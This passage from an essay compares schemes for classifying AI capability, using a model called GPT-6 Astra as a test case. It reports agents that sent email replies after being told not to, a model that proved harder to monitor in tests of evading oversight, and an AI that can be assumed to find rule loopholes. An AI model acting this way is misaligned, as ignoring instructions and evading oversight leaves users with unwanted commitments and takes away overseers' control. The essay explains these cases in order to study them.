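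A better reply is that performing a task well and having worth are separate matters. Vallor herself distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes Brockman as saying that Astra works through spreadsheets and forms "often at superhuman speed". That claim is only about speed and, even if true, doesn't make people who work more slowly less valuable. Vallor also gives examples of people valuing activities that machines have made unnecessary, such as cooking despite microwaves and running outdoors despite treadmills.

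Vallor's objection is stronger against "superhuman AI" as a name for a whole system, which does suggest comparing the machine with a person. Writers would lose little by avoiding that phrase. Vallor agrees that society urgently needs to govern powerful AI, and a warning that a system can break into hospital computers is just as alarming without the word "superhuman".

### Profiles and labels for one task

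The most obvious replacement for a single label is a capability profile, such as the one Burnell and colleagues plan to build from ten faculties. A profile shows what a system is good and bad at. It suits AI well because, as Norman observes in *Beyond Human Categories*, generative AI is both a specialist and a generalist, which people rarely are.

A law firm that sees a profile of ten scores still has to decide whether to buy the system. It can do so without an overall score by setting a separate pass mark for each ability it needs, perhaps a high one for reading contracts and none for mathematics. But a system with a good average score for reading contracts may still get one type of clause wrong every time.

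Another option is to use the old labels only with one task and one human baseline. "Superhuman" would then mean, for example, "better than generalist physicians at diagnosing written-up cases", which anyone can check. The Levels of AGI table specifies its baseline with percentiles of skilled adults, but a full label would also include the tools, the time allowed and the date.

Forlini's article on the launch of Astra shows why the label should include the test conditions. She reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an enhanced setup and 66% with the standard one. The day after publication, *Fortune* added a note that it had updated the story to clarify these results and the test conditions.

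Labels like these don't show how well a system will do on a different task, and a company can choose the baseline that makes its product look good. They are also too long for a headline, which is probably why people drop the details.

### When human advice stops helping

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, keeps the comparison with people but adds more categories. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* compares an AI with its own operators or programmers, one field at a time, and explains what each category should lead them to expect. These are six of its eight:

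| Category | Meaning | What the operators should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can't do anything they can't do | No surprising tactics |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but sometimes makes a surprising move | Surprising tactics, but no surprising results |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | They can't rely on winning |
| Superhuman | Always wins | It may do things that people find impossible |
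| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its results | It sees every opportunity that a person sees |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better, or wins in ways people don't understand | It may act too fast for them to respond, or win from a very bad position |

"Efficient" is the most useful label to add. Arbital dates superhuman chess to 2006 but places chess programs at about the efficient level only in 2016, when teams of people and computers were starting to lose to computers alone. For roughly the decade between, programs could beat any human player but could still benefit from human help.

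Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 60 of them correctly. The doctor is right about six of the ten patients the AI gets wrong. If she can recognize those six cases and overrules the AI only then, together they get 96 right. In that case, the AI is superhuman compared with her but not efficient. If she can't tell when the AI is wrong and always insists on her own answer, they get 60 right.

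Arbital notes that an AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it makes moves that human masters can see are wrong. KataGo, the Go program that lost to an amateur who knew its weakness, is an example. Claude Fable 5.2 wasn't efficient at designing a website about Auden either, since Mollick's comments improved the result each time.

This category matters for safety. If a person can find a loophole in a rule, the operators of an AI that is efficient at finding loopholes should assume it has found that one too, whereas a less capable AI might have missed it.

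Genewein and colleagues considered applying a similar idea to a whole system, by defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people helping. An uneven system would fail this test if people could still make up for any important weakness. They chose a lower bar, partly because people might keep extending their own abilities with AI, and partly because the stricter definition could suggest that people had become obsolete, even though someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

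Knowing the optimal performance on a task can rule out unpleasant surprises about how far machines will surpass people. For example, no machine will ever be far better than a competent adult at tic-tac-toe. But hardly any real work has a known limit, so the "optimal" category is seldom useful outside games.

"Efficient" is also hard to test outside games, because researchers have to compare the AI alone with the AI plus various people, and most benchmarks test only the AI. Since Arbital compares an AI with its operators, the same program might be superhuman relative to a small business and infrahuman relative to the company that built it.

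Arbital suggests perhaps avoiding the term "human-level" altogether, because it sometimes derails a conversation when somebody objects that AI won't have a humanlike balance of abilities. It also warns that an ability important for safety, such as big-picture awareness, might appear before or after an AI reaches human level overall.

### Thresholds for danger

AI companies' safety frameworks don't need an overall ranking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for particular kinds of danger, including those from biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities and from AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks.

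According to OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. The attacks must cover all levels of severity.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

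Neither condition depends on how well people do these things. A model could be Critical even if it were slower than the best human hackers or hopeless at everything else. The threshold is used to decide whether a system could do a particular kind of serious harm and so needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. It then announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI (2026) confirmed at the launch that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The Critical rating had consequences whether or not Astra was AGI, a question Brockman left to readers.

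Thresholds like these cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgement, and the company making that judgement also wants to sell the model. A cybersecurity rating also doesn't measure other dangers, such as how hard a model is to monitor. Fried reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which OpenAI called a serious decline.

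### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the three stages and ask how much a mind resembles ours. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest we have met. They also distinguish outward familiarity, acting like us, from inward familiarity, using the same mental processes to do it. A chatbot can be outwardly familiar in conversation and inwardly very strange.

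"Us" needs a definition here, just as "human-level" does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a typical student will find a classmate's mind more familiar than the mind of someone who can instantly name the weekday of any date, but they don't claim that familiar minds are better.

This scheme shows how far we can rely on our experience of people to predict what a system will do. For a strange system, that is not very far. Somebody who does well on an IQ test can probably also plan a trip and follow a conversation, but we can't conclude the same about an AI from a high score. Nor does one bizarre mistake show that an AI lacks general intelligence.

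Chilson and Schwitzgebel support the second half of this warning with research on image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a program that normally recognizes such pictures gets it wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. This challenged some critics who had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs had only a superficial grasp of the pictures.

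Benchmark scores correlate strongly across AI models, so a model that scores higher than others on one test will probably score higher on other tests too. One good result is therefore decent evidence of how an AI compares with other AIs, but much weaker evidence that it can do whatever a person with the same score could do.

A single failure can also be enough to rule out an AI for a particular job. Norman set up AI agents to sort his email and draft replies, and told them not to send anything. They sent the replies anyway, agreeing to things he didn't want to do, and he shut them down after friends told him the messages didn't sound like him. The failure was a good reason to stop using the agents, though it is little evidence of how intelligent they are in general.

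Calling a system strange doesn't show whether it is capable or dangerous. Norman also wants to abandon human categories, and he suggests treating AI as one part of a network in which thinking is spread across people, tools and documents. That approach is sensible for designing an office, but it doesn't give regulators anything to measure.

### One system under six schemes

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because its results are mixed. It gets nearly full marks for research-level mathematics, but its work is as good as the professional's on only about one freelance project in five.

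| Scheme | How it classifies Astra | What this reveals | What this hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers | AGI according to Brockman, but not according to Goertzel | It is broad enough for people to argue about | All its particular strengths and weaknesses |
| Capability profile | Superb at research mathematics, below professionals at freelance projects | Where it is likely to be useful | Odd failures within each ability |
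| One task, one baseline | On ARC-AGI-3, below the human baseline with the standard setup | Exactly what the testers compared | Everything except those games |
| Arbital's categories | Probably infrahuman at freelance projects, compared with the professionals | A skilled person can probably still improve its work | Its danger in other fields |
| Danger thresholds | Critical in cybersecurity | It needs strong safeguards | Its usefulness, and dangers that nobody listed |
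| Familiar or strange | Strange | Experience with people is a poor guide to its mistakes | How capable it is |

Arbital's row is the least certain. "Par-human" is defensible because a system that equals the professional on a fifth of projects sometimes wins, but "infrahuman" seems closer.

The classifications don't contradict each other, because they describe different things. A client choosing a freelancer needs to know that Astra falls short on about four projects in five. A hospital's security team needs to know that Astra may be able to break into well-protected computers without help. Neither would learn this from hearing whether Astra is human-level.
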